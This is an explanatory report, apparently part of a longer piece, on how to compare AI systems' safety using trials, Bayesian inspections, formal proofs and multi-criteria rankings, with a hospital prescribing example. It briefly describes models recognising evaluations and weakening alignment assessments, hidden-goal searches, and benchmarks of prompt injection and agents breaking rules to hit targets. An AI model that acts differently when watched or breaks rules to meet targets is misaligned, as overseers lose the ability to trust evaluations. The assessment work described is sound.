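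Moy and Ledinot add that errors in aircraft already in service tend to be in the requirements more than in the code, and that no formal method can detect every missing requirement. So aviation's good record of implementing requirements is not evidence that C's engineers chose the right ones.

The precedent fits C's gate fairly well because engineers wrote the gate to a specification. If the hospital had planned to test whether the gate blocks thousands of excessive doses, it can skip most of those tests once C's developer has met the four duties and shown that the installed program matches the proof. Pharmacists can check the dose table instead. The hospital still has to test the complete system, count the needed doses that the gate blocks, and test for wrong drugs and missed allergies as thoroughly as it does for A.

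The precedent does not fit the language models in any of the three systems, because no one wrote them to a specification. Lee and colleagues also point out that the company running an AI application often depends on another company's model, which can change without notice. C's proof still holds after such a change because it applies to any draft the model might produce. Even a small update may invalidate B's inspection, and B's developer would then have to repeat it.

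| Evidence | What it supports | What it assumes | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | An estimated rate of harm in cases like those tested | Test cases resemble real ones, and the model behaves the same in both | A higher failure rate on live notes |
| Written reasoning | A lead on why the model acted as it did | The text reflects what caused the answer | A change to the prompt that alters the answer for a reason the text left out |
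| Erasing or altering a pattern of activations | The model relies on that pattern in the cases examined | The change did not damage anything else | Erasing an unrelated pattern has the same effect |
| A search for hidden goals that finds none | A lower chance of the kinds of goal the search can detect | Detection and false-alarm rates from planted flaws apply to this model | Inspectors miss flaws that outsiders plant in copies of the model |
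| Formal proof | The stated property holds in every case the proof covers | The specification captures the harm, and the description matches the running system | A wrong dose limit, a route around the gate or a change of units |

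## Expressing unlike evidence as probabilities

Tests, inspections and proofs rest on different assumptions, but each can change an assessor's estimate of how likely a given harm is. The best way to put the systems on a common scale is therefore to estimate the probability that each will cause the same harm over the same period. The assessor could then compare A, B and C directly and say, for example, that A is twice as likely as B to cause the harm. But each estimate depends on how much the assessor trusts the assumptions behind a safety argument, and a modest change in that trust can reverse the ranking.

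The evidence from all three developers has to be relevant to the chosen event. For the hospital, the event could be a mass overdose, in which a single fault causes ten or more patients to receive a seriously harmful dose during the system's first year on the wards. The hospital's numbers below are all invented.

### What a clean run of trials can establish

A's developer runs 3,000 trials, each simulating a full year of orders, and none ends in a mass overdose. The true probability could still be above zero, because a rare failure may simply not have come up. If p is the probability of a mass overdose in a year, and the trials are independent, the chance that all n trials are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor looks for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

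(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound is 0.001, or one mass overdose in 1,000 years. If the true probability were any higher, 3,000 trials would all succeed less than 5 percent of the time. An assessor who wants 99 percent confidence has to use 4.6/n instead. A single failure among the trials raises the 95 percent bound to about 4.7/n.

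The bound applies to whatever one trial represents. If each trial were a single order, the same clean run would show only that the probability is below 0.001 per order. A hospital that writes 100,000 orders a year could still expect up to 100 such events a year. Establishing the yearly bound with single-order trials would take about 300 million clean orders.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. If A's developer wrote 300 scenarios and reworded each one ten times, the 3,000 trials might provide little more evidence than 300 independent ones, and the bound would be close to 0.01.

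For very rare events, the number of trials required is impractical. Bounding an event's probability at one in a million per year would take 3 million simulated years in which the event never occurs. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software but states that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

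### Putting a number on trust in the assumptions

The rule of three takes for granted that the simulated patients resemble real ones and that A behaves the same way outside a test. Let c be the assessor's confidence that an argument's assumptions hold. The overall probability of harm then splits into two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm | assumptions hold) × c + P(harm | assumptions fail) × (1 − c)

The vertical bar means "given that". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a weather forecast to explain the difference between a claim and confidence in it. A forecaster says that tomorrow will be sunny, and past records show that such forecasts are right 95 percent of the time. That figure describes the forecasting method, not the weather. Similarly, c describes how reliable the argument is, and the developer's own result describes how safe the system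 would be if the argument were right.

The assessor is 90 percent sure of A's assumptions and thinks that, if they fail, a mass overdose has a 5 percent chance of happening within the year. A's estimate is

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0059.

About 85 percent of that estimate comes from the second part, where A's trials are uninformative. If A's developer ran a hundred times as many trials, the estimate would fall only to 0.0050. Raising c to 0.95, perhaps by checking the simulated notes against real ones, would lower it to 0.0035 with no extra trials. After a few thousand clean trials, the developer would do better to spend its money on that check than on more trials.

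This calculation mixes an upper bound, 0.001, with a best guess, 0.05, but replacing the bound with a best guess makes little difference here. If the assessor starts by treating every value of p as equally likely, the average estimate after n clean trials is 1/(n + 2), and A's total becomes 0.0053.

For C, a mass overdose is impossible if the proof's assumptions hold. The assessor is less sure of those assumptions, mainly because of the dose table, and sets c at 0.8. With the same 5 percent chance of harm if the assumptions fail, C's estimate is

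0 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01.

C's developer has made a stronger claim than A's, but the assessor has less confidence in it and so assigns C the higher probability of harm.

### Turning an inspection into a probability

B's developer has neither a failure rate nor a theorem, so the assessor can start with a prior, meaning an estimate made before seeing the inspection results, and adjust it to reflect them. Here the prior is a 5 percent chance that B has a hidden flaw that would cause a mass overdose within the year. The inspection, which would detect 70 percent of such flaws and raise a false alarm for 10 percent of sound systems, finds nothing.

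Counting makes the adjustment easier to follow. Of 10,000 imaginary systems like B, 500 have the flaw, and the inspection misses 150 of them. The other 9,500 are sound, and the inspection clears 8,550. So 8,700 systems pass, of which 150 are flawed. In symbols,

P(flaw | clean inspection) = (0.05 × 0.3) / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 0.017.

This is Bayes' theorem. The result is easier to interpret as odds, the probability of a flaw divided by the probability of no flaw. A clean inspection multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.9, or one third, whatever they were before. If the assessor's prior had been 1 percent, the probability of a flaw after a clean inspection would have been about 0.3 percent, and with a prior of 10 percent it would have been about 3.6 percent.

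Nobody has a record from which to estimate the prior, and detection and false-alarm rates measured on planted flaws may not apply to natural ones. B's figure also omits mass overdoses not caused by a hidden flaw, such as those from a misreading of units repeated across a ward.

### How the order changes

A looks safest on these figures, at about 0.006, followed by C at 0.010 and B at 0.017. In the table, one judgement changes at a time.

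| Change to the starting figures | A | B | C | Safest to least safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0059 | 0.0172 | 0.0100 | A, C, B |
| Confidence in A's assumptions is 0.95 | 0.0035 | 0.0172 | 0.0100 | A, C, B |
| Confidence in A's assumptions is 0.7 | 0.0157 | 0.0172 | 0.0100 | C, A, B |
| A has 300,000 clean trials | 0.0050 | 0.0172 | 0.0100 | A, C, B |
| B's prior chance of a flaw is 0.01 | 0.0059 | 0.0034 | 0.0100 | B, A, C |
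| Harm has a 2 percent chance if C's assumptions fail | 0.0059 | 0.0172 | 0.0040 | C, A, B |

Any of the three systems can rank first, and the one row that adds test evidence leaves the order unchanged. Raising confidence in A's assumptions from 0.7 to 0.95 lowers A's estimate from about 0.016 to 0.003, a factor of about five. Two careful assessors could read the same documents and choose opposite ends of that range. Before the Challenger accident of 1986, NASA estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

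The calculation is still useful because it shows which disagreements matter. A ranks above C if c, the confidence in A's assumptions, exceeds about 0.82, and above B if c exceeds about 0.67. An assessor who can't say whether c is 0.87 or 0.93 may be quite sure that it is above 0.82. For B to match C, the inspection would need to detect about 83 percent of flaws instead of 70, which gives B's developer a definite target.

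If the plausible range for c includes 0.82, the assessor should leave A and C unranked and publish the figures behind both estimates.

### Combining several lines of evidence

If C's language model is the same one sold as A, C cannot be more likely than A to cause an overdose, yet C's estimate is higher. That estimate is mistakenly based on C's proof alone, when A's 3,000 trials are also evidence about C. An estimate can reflect which evidence a developer happened to submit as much as how safe the system is.

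Safety engineers call an argument multi-legged when it has several separate lines of support. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, compare this to fitting two different safety devices, either of which can prevent an accident. They studied an argument about an idealised safety system, with statistical testing as one leg and software verification as the other. They modelled it with a Bayesian belief network, which links uncertain quantities and gives each one a table of probabilities that depend on the others. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the second leg reduced doubt about the claim by two-thirds.

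It is tempting to go further and multiply the doubts. The assessor has a doubt of 0.1 about A's trials and 0.2 about C's proof. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.02, and a 5 percent chance of harm in that case gives an estimate of 0.001. (This leaves out the small chance that sound trials missed a rare failure.)

But the simulation may use C's dose table to decide what counts as an overdose. If so, when a wrong entry lets an overdose past the gate, the simulation would score it as correct. If the proof's assumptions fail whenever the trials mislead, the chance of both is 0.1, five times as high. If a wrong table accounts for only half the chance that the trials mislead, the chance of both is about 0.058.

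The same thing can happen with two inspections of B. If a second team's mistakes are independent of the first's, another clean result lowers the probability of a flaw from 0.017 to 0.006. If both teams use tools that miss the same kinds of flaw, the probability stays at 0.017.

Littlewood and Wright also found something stranger, which is that a second leg can support a claim and still reduce confidence in it. An example with C's gate shows how this could happen. Before seeing any evidence, the assessor considers three possibilities:

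| Possibility | Initial probability | Chance that the tests pass | Chance that the proof succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dose table is right and the gate is safe | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The dose table is right but the gate has a bug | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0 |
| The dose table is far too permissive, so the gate is unsafe | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The proof succeeds for only half of the safe gates because the proof tool often fails on complicated rules. A table that permits almost everything leaves little to prove, so the tool always succeeds.

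Passing the tests raises the assessor's confidence that the gate is safe from 60 to 85 percent. A successful proof, without any tests, would raise it from 60 to 75 percent. With both, confidence is

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.75.

So the proof supports the claim on its own but lowers confidence by ten points when it follows the tests. The tests had already ruled out nearly all the bugs, and the main remaining worry was a permissive table, which makes a successful proof more likely. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether such reversals happen when experts judge real systems. The example is a reason to look for assumptions that two legs share and try to remove them. For example, pharmacists could write a separate dose table for the simulation without seeing the one in C's gate.

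### The dispute over quantified confidence

Engineers have long disagreed about whether to attach numbers to safety cases. Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed the main proposals for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. The inventors of these techniques had usually supported them with one example in which the calculation gave a sensible answer. Graydon and Holloway altered such examples and showed that the techniques could also give implausible answers. They concluded that the techniques need further validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

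They examined twelve proposals, by Rushby's (2017) count. Some used Bayesian networks like the one in Littlewood and Wright's study. Others used Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. For example, an assessor could assign 0.6 to a claim being true and 0.1 to it being false, and leave 0.3 undecided.

Averaging or multiplying confidence figures can give misleading results. A system might have ten hazards, all of which its developer must control. If the assessor's confidence is 0.99 for nine of them and zero for the tenth, because nobody has studied it, the average is 0.89, which is too high for a system with an unexamined hazard. Multiplying the ten figures gives zero, which is correct. But for a system with 100 hazards and a confidence of 0.99 in each, multiplication gives only 0.37, even though the developer may have done excellent work.

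Despite such problems, engineers have a reason to quantify their confidence. Rushby points out that regulators already accept less assurance when the stakes are lower. DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for Level D, the lowest level that has any. Engineers who drop 45 objectives should have some idea of how much confidence they lose.

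One reply to Graydon and Holloway is to check the logic of a safety case before calculating anything. Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases, takes this approach, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) describe in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*. Reviewers search for defeaters, specific doubts that would undermine part of the argument. Until they refute a defeater or accept it as a residual doubt, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that one. The unstudied tenth hazard would therefore stop the assessment, whatever the average was.

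Only then do the assessors attach probabilities, and they have two simple ways to combine them. The product method multiplies the confidence in each part and assumes that the parts are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1:

confidence ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

Here dᵢ is the probability that part i is wrong. Barrett and colleagues list independence among this method's assumptions too, but the inequality holds without it, because the probability that at least one part is wrong cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, however the parts are related. The sum of doubts is therefore the safer choice when an assessor suspects that two parts share a weakness.

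Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on a small part of a safety case about AI-assisted cyberattacks. The claim was that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. This depended on detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five, and shutting the system down within one more. They assigned illustrative confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 to the evidence for these steps, and others to the reasoning that connected them. The product method gave an overall confidence of 0.2. The sum-of-doubts method gave a confidence below zero, which they rounded up to zero.

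Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95 percent. The fragment had seven parts, so under the product method each part needs a probability p such that p⁷ = 0.95, or p ≈ 0.993. The sum of doubts allows a total doubt of 0.05 across the seven parts and gives nearly the same answer. They think 99.3 percent would be extremely difficult to achieve for any of the parts, let alone all seven, and a complete safety case would have many more parts. They caution that the result applies to arguments in which every part is necessary. An argument with alternative lines of support could do better.

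Both methods also tend to give more thorough safety cases lower scores, because every added claim with any uncertainty lowers the total. This matters especially when comparing rivals. If every part has a confidence of 0.99, a case with 7 parts scores 0.93 and a case with 20 parts scores 0.82, even though the second developer may only have written down assumptions that the first left out. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to raise the score by hand to reward smaller, better-justified steps, but two assessors are unlikely to make the same adjustment. An assessor comparing A, B and C would do better to divide all three arguments into the same steps before assigning any numbers.

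To estimate the probabilities for individual parts, Barrett and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, read one another's reasons and revise. They used language models in place of human experts, ran the procedure ten times, and reported the average and the spread. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce than a human panel's. But the independence problem recurs, because agreement among ten runs is weak evidence of accuracy if the models share a mistaken belief.

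Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend probabilities mainly for less critical systems and doubt that reliable absolute values are often achievable. Barrett and colleagues still favour making the estimates, because doing so exposes weak points and leads to a better safety case.

Conservative bounds offer another reply to the critics. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who can state only part of a belief, such as 99 percent confidence that a system fails on fewer than one in 100,000 uses. The expert says nothing about the other 1 percent. A conservative assessor fills that gap with the worst possibility, which is that the system always fails. If x is the expert's doubt and y is the claimed failure rate, the probability of failure on the next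 use is at most

x + y(1 − x) = x + y − xy.

For this expert the bound is 0.01001, or about 1 in 100, which is a thousand times the claimed rate. To support even a modest claim of 1 in 1,000, the expert would need more than 99.9 percent confidence. For the hospital, the formula gives 0.101 for A and 0.2 for C, almost exactly the assessor's doubts about the two arguments. These bounds are valid, but ranking systems by them amounts to ranking how much the assessor trusts each developer's argument.

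Test results can greatly tighten a conservative bound. Suppose the assessor is 80 percent sure that C can never cause a mass overdose and has no opinion about the remaining 20 percent. Before any trials, the worst-case probability of a mass overdose is 0.2. After 3,000 clean trials, the assessor can no longer plausibly believe that C usually fails. The worst case is now a failure rate of about 1 in 2,800, low enough that the trials could have missed it, and the overall probability falls to about 0.00003. That figure is valid only if the trials would have exposed the failure. If they used the wrong dose table, they rule out nothing, and the bound returns to 0.2.

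### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A real developer's evidence is messier than these examples. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning aims or habits the company did not intend. The argument rests on eight claims that mix several kinds of evidence. One is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities. Others concern how likely serious misalignment is, whether safeguards would limit the harm, and whether Anthropic has considered the right threats.

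Anthropic makes a multi-legged argument that severe misalignment showing up across all settings is "very unlikely". The argument has four grounds: experience with earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and its assessment of their alignment. Each ground alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

The combined strength of the four pieces of evidence depends on whether they share weaknesses. If each independently halved the odds of misalignment, together they would cut the odds to a sixteenth, but they would only halve the odds if a model that could defeat one could defeat them all. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. This possible shared weakness would affect the alignment assessment and probably also the conclusions drawn from earlier models.

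METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. The best guess of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

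In terms of the formula, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the probability of catastrophe was low even if the models were misaligned, because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They did not have high confidence that the models were aligned. Limited capability is a reasonable basis for judging July's models, but it could weaken with each more capable release. If another developer's risk were equally low because of strong safeguards, the two developers would have the same rating today but might differ considerably a year later. An assessor should therefore publish both parts of the formula for each system along with the total.

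The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion during that process.

METR (2026) raised a related doubt in its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was, given that the model could recognise evaluations. The same question arises about the detection rate of B's inspection.

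More access does not necessarily produce a precise number. For a companion review in November, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data about how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

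Ratings in words make comparison even harder. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, points out that Anthropic's rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. Readers cannot tell from these words whether the estimated risk doubled or grew tenfold. Two developers might also both rate their risk "low" when one's risk is ten times the other's, and a reader could not tell which was safer.

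In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to spend less effort checking companies' conclusions, and to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions and judge the evaluators' work. For the hospital, this would mean publishing the test results, the prior, the inspection's error rates and the reasons for each value of c. A reader who trusted C's dose table more than the assessor did could then change 0.8 to 0.95 and see C's estimate fall to 0.0025, below A's.

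Commercial secrecy limits how far assessors can follow this advice. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its November assessment, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe what was missing, but outsiders could not repeat its weighing of the evidence.

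## Scoring and ranking systems on several criteria

Probabilities let the hospital compare A, B and C on a single event, such as a mass overdose. But the hospital also cares about leaked records, missed allergies and the work that a cautious system leaves to staff, and the best system on one of these criteria may be the worst on another. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria at once. Most of these methods rank all the systems by giving each an overall score, but the ranking depends on weights that express somebody's values. An assessor can use MCDA to find which systems rank above others under every reasonable set of weights, and should publish only those orderings as findings about safety.

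### Criteria, scales and swing weights

Two public bodies have tried multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) on options that are hard to compare, following much the same steps. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used it for nuclear energy systems, including designs that nobody has built, and described its method in *Application of Multi-criteria Decision Analysis Methods to Comparative Evaluation of Nuclear Energy* (2019). The European Medicines Agency (EMA) tried it on drugs, whose benefits and side effects have no common unit.

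Analysts first choose the criteria and have to avoid counting the same thing twice. If the hospital lists "wrong drug" and "missed allergy" separately, an order of penicillin for an allergic patient could count against a system under both. The IAEA recommends using fewer than about 20 criteria and warns that a large group of experts in one field tends to add too many for that field. A hospital panel of six security engineers and one pharmacist might choose six criteria for privacy and one for overdoses, which would give privacy a large influence before anyone had discussed weights.

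For each criterion, the analysts then choose a worst and a best level and convert everything in between to a score from 0 to 100. The conversion doesn't have to be linear. In an example from EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 3 report* (2011), an imaginary arthritis drug scores 100 if no patients develop cancer, 50 if 0.5 percent do, 20 at 1 percent, 5 at 1.5 percent and 0 at 2 percent or more. An increase from 0 to 0.5 percent therefore lowers the score by 50 points, while an increase from 1.5 to 2 percent lowers it by 5.

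These scores can't be added yet, because 10 points on one criterion may matter far more than 10 on another. The EMA compares the problem to thermometers. A rise of 5 degrees Celsius equals a rise of 9 degrees Fahrenheit, so the two have to be converted to a common scale before they are added. Swing weights do this conversion. Each weight measures how much a move from worst to best on one criterion matters compared with the same move on the others. To find the weights, an analyst can ask a panel to imagine a system at the worst level on every criterion and choose the criterion they would most like to move to its best level. That swing gets 100 points, and the panel rates the other swings against it.

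Suppose system A seriously harms 8 patients per 100,000 and leaks 100 records, while system B harms 4 and leaks 400. The hospital sets its scales at 0 to 20 patients harmed and 0 to 500 records leaked. The panel decides that preventing 500 leaked records matters a quarter as much as preventing 20 serious harms, which gives weights of 0.2 for leaks and 0.8 for harms.

| | Score for serious harm (weight 0.8) | Score for leaks (weight 0.2) | Total |
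|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | 64 |
| B | 80 | 20 | 68 |

B ranks above A under the panel's weights, which treat one serious harm as being as bad as 100 leaked records. B harms 4 fewer patients but leaks 300 more records, so it ranks higher whenever one harm is worse than 75 leaked records. This doesn't refute Raz's view that some harms have no exact rate of exchange, but the panel may not need an exact rate. If its members can't decide whether one harm is as bad as 100 leaked records or 1,000, but are sure the figure is above 75, they can still rank B above A.

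The weights the panel gives privacy and safety should depend on how much the systems differ on each. The panel could easily go wrong if the analyst asked only whether privacy matters more than safety. If the best system leaks 5 records and the worst leaks 10, even a panel that cares a lot about privacy should give that difference very little weight.

### When adding up is valid

For n criteria, the total score of a system is

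V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1.

Here vᵢ is the system's score on criterion i and wᵢ is that criterion's swing weight. The formula is valid only if the value of an improvement on one criterion does not depend on how the system performs on the others. For example, if preventing ten leaks is worth 2 points for a system that causes many overdoses, it must also be worth 2 points for a system that causes none.

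That seems reasonable for leaks and overdoses, but it fails for the parts of a single causal chain. Suppose the hospital scored C's language model for how rarely it drafts an overdose and C's gate for how reliably it blocks one. A better model would prevent many overdoses if the gate were broken, but no more if the gate already blocked them all. The hospital should instead multiply the probability that the model drafts an overdose by the probability that the gate fails to block it, as in its formula for expected harm, and use the result as a single criterion.

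A total can also hide a disastrous score on one criterion, because high scores on the others can make up for it. Suppose mass overdose has a weight of 0.4, and leaks and unfinished work have 0.3 each. A system that scores 0 for mass overdose and 100 for the other two gets 60 overall, and ranks above a system that scores 50 on all three.

*A Comparative Analysis of Ethical and Safety Gaps in LLMs* (Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen, 2025) proposes a score for language models called the Relative Danger Coefficient. It adds up a model's vague, partly unsafe and directly unsafe answers, giving more weight to the worse ones. If complete bomb-making instructions weighed four times as much as a vague hint, a model that gave four hints would get the same total as a model that gave the instructions once. The score also includes a penalty for critically unsafe answers, which helps, but a user would still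 have to decide how large that penalty should be.

Multiplying scores instead of adding them makes it harder for high scores to offset a very low one. In the simplest version, a single score of zero makes the whole product zero. The IAEA suggests that a multiplicative form is more likely to suit studies of safety and security, where a system is only as good as its weakest part. It still chose the additive form for its own tool, mainly because the results are easier to interpret.

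### Pairwise weights and vetoes

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) is another way to obtain weights. Panel members compare criteria two at a time and say how many times more important one is than the other. If serious harm is three times as important as leaks, and leaks are twice as important as unfinished work, then harm should be six times as important as unfinished work. If the panel says four times, its answers conflict, and the analyst can ask it to reconsider.

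In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), experts judge how many times more important one criterion is than another. People find such questions easy to answer, and the IAEA considers AHP suitable when experts can offer only qualitative judgements. But the answers are unreliable when nobody specifies the range of performance on each criterion. AHP also adds up weighted scores, so a good score on one criterion can still offset a disastrous score on another.

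Outranking methods compare systems two at a time, without needing an overall score. In ELECTRE, the best known, one system outranks another if it is at least as good on criteria that carry enough of the total weight, such as two-thirds, and is not worse on any criterion by more than a set amount, called the veto threshold. With a veto threshold of 40 points, the system that scored 0 for mass overdose could not outrank the one that scored 50, however well it protected privacy.

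For hazards of this kind, an outranking method with a veto is therefore a better choice than AHP or a weighted sum. But a veto only compares systems with each other. If every system on the market has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a mass overdose each year, none is much worse than the rest and no veto applies. The hospital therefore needs to set an absolute limit and remove any system that exceeds it before ranking the rest. The IAEA likewise treats comparison as a supplement to the safety assessments that national rules require, and states that "only safe systems can be compared".

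### A worked ranking of four models

Li and colleagues' agent tests give a realistic example. The table lists the share of cases in which each model behaved unsafely, so lower is better. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones have superseded them.

| Model | AgentHarm (harmful tasks) | AgentDojo (prompt injection) | ODCV-Bench (breaking rules to meet a target) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
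| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The fourth test, InjecAgent, is missing because it measures prompt injection, as AgentDojo does, and including both would count that hazard twice.

With equal weights, Qwen comes first and Grok last. But there is no particular reason for equal weights. Let w be the weight on AgentDojo, and let the other two tests share the rest equally. Then

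Claude's score = w × 1.00 + (1 − w) × 0.09 = 0.09 + 0.91w

Grok's score = w × 0.40 + (1 − w) × 0.705 = 0.705 − 0.305w.

Grok and Claude score equally when w is about 0.51, and Grok ranks as safer than Claude when w is higher. Claude ranks first overall when w is below 0.18, Qwen when w is between 0.18 and 0.83, and Grok when w is above 0.83.

Different buyers could reasonably choose different weights. A company whose agent reads emails from strangers has good reason to put more than half the weight on prompt injection, while one whose agent sees only internal files might give it a tenth. The two companies would rank Claude and Grok in opposite orders, and neither would be wrong. An assessor who published the equal-weight average as the only safety ranking would mislead at least one of them.

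### How adding a third system reverses two others

Many analysts stretch each scale to fit the systems they happen to be comparing. The best system on each test gets 0, the worst gets 1, and the others fall in between. This looks fair because every test then covers the same range. But the overall scores of the four models, with equal weights, depend on whether Grok is in the set:

| Model | Score without Grok | Score with Grok |
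|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.20 | | 0.67 |

GPT-5.4 ranks as safer than Claude in the first column and less safe in the second, although neither model's results have changed. This is a rank reversal, in which adding or removing a third option changes the order of the other two.

The cause is AgentHarm, where the models' rates run only from 0.04 to 0.06 without Grok. Rescaling that range to run from 0 to 1 turns Claude's 0.06 into the worst possible score of 1. Adding Grok, which has a rate of 0.74, makes the range 35 times as wide and lowers Claude's score to 0.03. Although the analyst kept the weights equal, one percentage point on AgentHarm counts for as much as 12 points on ODCV-Bench without Grok, but only about 0.8 with it.

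The AgentHarm gap that puts GPT-5.4 ahead is also far too small to trust. Each model attempted 50 tasks, so GPT-5.4's score of 0.04 means two failures and Claude's 0.06 means three. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 1 to 13 percent for GPT-5.4 and 2 to 16 percent for Claude. If Claude had failed one task fewer, all three models would have tied on AgentHarm, and Claude would have ranked above GPT-5.4 whether or not Grok was included. The gap between Claude and GPT-5.4 on ODCV-Bench, 0.24 against 0.12, is better supported, though it is only about twice its standard error.

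When the set contains only two systems, stretched scales give the better one 0 and the other 1 on each test, whether they differ by one failure or a thousand. GPT-5.4 and Claude would then get equal overall scores, because each wins one test and they tie on AgentDojo. GPT-5.4 can therefore rank above, below or level with Claude, depending on which other models an analyst includes.

Fixing the ends of each scale prevents this. If 0 always means that a model never fails and 1 that it always fails, the scores are the raw rates, and Claude (0.39) stays ahead of GPT-5.4 (0.43) whichever other models are added. The assessor should choose the ends before seeing any results and ask the panel for swing weights over those ranges. If an analyst has to widen a scale later, raising that criterion's weight in proportion also avoids a reversal, which happens when the weights are left unchanged. The original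 form of AHP can produce the same kind of reversal because it scores the options relative to one another.

The IAEA favours fitted scales in most cases, especially when there are few options, because these scales separate the scores more clearly. It based this advice partly on simulations with 10,000 sets of randomly generated results. It also warns that fitted scales may exaggerate differences. They may be acceptable for a government that chooses once from a short list and sets its weights for that list. They are a poor choice for a public ranking that must add new systems every month, and clearer separation is no advantage if the systems are about equally safe.

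### Arrow's theorem

An assessor who distrusts scales and weights could rank the systems on each hazard separately and combine the rankings by majority. Suppose the order from safest to least safe is A, B, C for overdoses, B, C, A for missed allergies, and C, A, B for leaks. A beats B on two of the three hazards, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Each system loses to another, so there is no safest system by majority.

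In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that this difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. He was writing about voters, but his theorem applies equally to criteria. With three or more systems and two or more criteria, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule produces a complete and consistent overall ranking from any possible set of rankings.
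- If one system ranks above another on every criterion, it also ranks above it overall.
- The overall order of two systems depends only on how each criterion orders those two.
- No single criterion decides every comparison by itself.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to weighted scores because Arrow assumed that a rule uses only the order of the systems on each criterion. Weighted scores also use the size of each gap, so a large difference in overdoses can outweigh a small one in leaks. Amartya Sen later showed that measuring the gaps doesn't avoid Arrow's result unless gaps on different criteria can be compared. Swing weights provide that comparison, so a panel has to choose them carefully rather than accept a software default.

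Fitted scales lose part of this advantage because Grok's results can change the order of Claude and GPT-5.4. When the ends of the scales are fixed, that order depends only on the two models' own scores and the weights.

The other way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to accept an incomplete ranking. A dominance rule ranks one system above another when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This rule meets Arrow's remaining conditions and needs no weights.

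### Orderings that hold under many weights

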